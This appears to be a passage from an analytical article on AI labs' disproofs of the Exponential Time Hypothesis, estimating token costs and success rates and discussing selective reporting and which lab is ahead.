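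Buckmaster also raised the concern that OpenAI might have benefited from private material in Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI replied that it had not accessed his or Alpöge's user data while pursuing the proof. It said that anonymised data from their use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out.

The episode shows that a rumour about one lab's success can be enough to make the other commit enormous computing power to a problem, and that a proof can follow within about a week. Two ETH disproofs in one month could come about this way, but the episode is not evidence that this happened in October, and an accusation about one problem should not be carried over to another. If anything, the publicity gave people at both companies a strong reason to keep careful records of how they reached their next results.

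### What 14 million output tokens cost

Anthropic reports that finding the core algorithm took 14 million output tokens, which would cost $700 at an assumed price of $50 per million. Anthropic describes the model as internal, so it has no customer price, and we could not infer its running cost from the price of a public Claude model.

Leech and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's October results took an average of 1 to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000 each, though they stress that both ranges are rough. That works out to $100 per million tokens at the low end of both ranges and $50 at the high end. At $100 per million, Claude's 14 million tokens would cost $1,400, which serves as a rough check on the order of magnitude.

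Anthropic's actual cost is unknown. It depends on the size of the model, the hardware, and how much text the model read and wrote. If many agents worked together and repeatedly read each other's output, reading could have been a large part of the cost. None of these figures include the cost of training.

At an assumed 100 tokens per second, one agent would need about 39 hours to write 14 million tokens, and 13 agents working in parallel would need about three. Aaronson gives roughly three hours of computing at the level of OpenAI's Pro service as the average for each problem solved in October. Claude's run therefore looks fairly ordinary for that month, although the conjecture was among the best known in the field.

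Axios reports that OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents for its Navier–Stokes proof and put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Each million would pay for about 1,400 runs at $700.

| Work | Reported effort | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's core algorithm for ETH | 14 million output tokens | $700 at an assumed $50 per million; real cost unknown |
| OpenAI's October results | About three hours of computing each | $100 to $1,000 each |
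| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | Roughly 10,000 agents | Millions of dollars |

The length of the run is less certain. If all the agents ran for a two-day weekend, they worked a total of 480,000 hours. If the run took 88 hours, a figure that neither Axios nor Howlett gives, they worked 880,000. At a constant 100 tokens per second, they would have produced about 170 billion or 320 billion tokens, which is 12,000 or 23,000 times as many as Anthropic reports for ETH. At $50 per million tokens, that would cost about $9 million or $16 million. Agents spend some of their time waiting for programs to finish, so the true total was probably lower, but the estimate is reasonably consistent with "millions of dollars".

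The gap between the two labs' figures does not show that Navier–Stokes was thousands of times harder than ETH. OpenAI was in a hurry in September and ran a huge number of agents in parallel, and its total presumably includes the many that contributed nothing to the result. Anthropic's figure may cover only the run that succeeded.

### Failed attempts and the denominator

Estimating the chance that a model will solve a problem requires counting its failures as well as its successes. OpenAI disclosed that it had tried roughly 4,000 problems for its October release, of which the model solved or advanced 372, or 9.3%. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 5.9% of the problems tried. Lance Fortnow, writing the day after the release in Computational Complexity's *Open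 No More* (2026), was deeply impressed by the results but noted that the model had solved under 10% of the problems given to it.

The choice of problems also affects the success rate. Leech and colleagues contrast the October figure with a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The model is unlikely to have become five times worse in between, so the October list was probably harder, or the earlier one was more carefully selected.

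Counting the failures also raises the cost per result. An average success appears to cost $100 to $1,000 on its own. If OpenAI spent as much on each failed attempt, the 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million in total, or about $1,100 to $10,800 for each reported result and $1,700 to $17,000 for each full solution.

The same adjustment can be applied to ETH, but only as an illustration. If Claude succeeded on 9.3% of the problems Anthropic gave it and used 14 million tokens on each, each success would have taken about 150 million tokens, or $7,500 at the assumed price. This is still cheap for such an important result. Even a lab with a much lower success rate could afford to attempt every well-known problem in a field.

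Repeated runs on one problem can hide a low success rate even more. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each run has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 runs. If the lab then describes only the successful run, readers may think the model can solve such problems reliably. Aaronson describes OpenAI's October figure as based on a single three-hour attempt per problem, which makes it much easier to interpret. Neither lab has said how many runs it made on ETH.

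OpenAI may have tried ETH before October and failed. If ETH was among the 4,000 problems, the model failed to disprove it on the first attempt, and a later run or a stronger model succeeded. Otherwise, OpenAI had overlooked one of the most famous conjectures in complexity theory, which is possible but would be odd. Knowing which happened would make it much easier to judge how reliably the model could have found the proof.

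Successes can also be absent from the public record. Aaronson noticed that OpenAI's October collection contained nothing on cryptography, and his sources told him that AI companies had discreetly begun to investigate whether their latest models could break important cryptographic systems. A company that found a weakness in one would have good reasons to delay publishing it. Anthropic gave its model's idea for 3SUM to Williams and Alman, who wrote the paper and received compensation. Counting the papers published under each lab's name would miss both kinds of result.

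A lab could remove much of this uncertainty by giving an outside body its list of problems before starting, then reporting the number of runs, the tokens used and the outcome for each problem. OpenAI did some of this in October when it reported the total number of problems and the average computing time, but it released prompts for only ten of the proofs.

### Autonomous discovery and the gap between the labs

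The two disproofs are strong evidence that AI models can find the main ideas for a major result in theoretical computer science. Lean has accepted both proofs, and no person had published anything close to either one. They would still be strong evidence if a rumour had drawn one lab to the problem, because a rumour would not have contained the octonion identity or OpenAI's mixtures.

How much the models did without human help is less certain, because the evidence comes from the companies and outsiders cannot test it. But academics at three universities, who had no product to promote, also credited the model with the central ideas in their July papers on unclonable encryption. Ragavan steered the model closely, while Ananth and Sahai left more of the direction to an automated system. Both approaches worked, so close human steering was not essential, at least for that problem.

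ETH was unusually well suited to this kind of search because it has a precise statement and Lean could check the answer. Disproving it is not evidence that a model can do the rest of a mathematician's job. In particular, neither disproof tests the separate skill of deciding which new questions are worth asking.

The disproofs narrow the range of plausible views about which lab is ahead. On 21 October, after the reported discoveries but before either announcement, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that Claude was "maybe not as good at proving theorems" as OpenAI's unreleased model but wrote them up better. He was presumably judging a Claude model that he could use himself. The ETH result came from an internal Claude model, so it does not contradict him, but it suggests that part of the difference he saw was between released and unreleased models.

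On ETH, both labs' models obtained the same exponent for general 3-SAT, apparently within a day or so of each other. Anthropic had followed OpenAI on the unit distance problem, and an Anthropic model supplied the idea first for 3SUM. This record makes it unlikely that either lab was far ahead in October 2026.

A shared discovery date still cannot measure the gap precisely, because it depends on when each lab started as well as on how good its model was. A stronger model that began in mid-October could finish on the same day as a weaker one that had been trying since August. The labs could also be equal on ETH and far apart across mathematics as a whole. OpenAI has published results on 372 problems along with the approximate number it attempted, and Anthropic has published nothing comparable. A proper comparison would give both models the same unsolved problems and the same number of tokens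 per problem.
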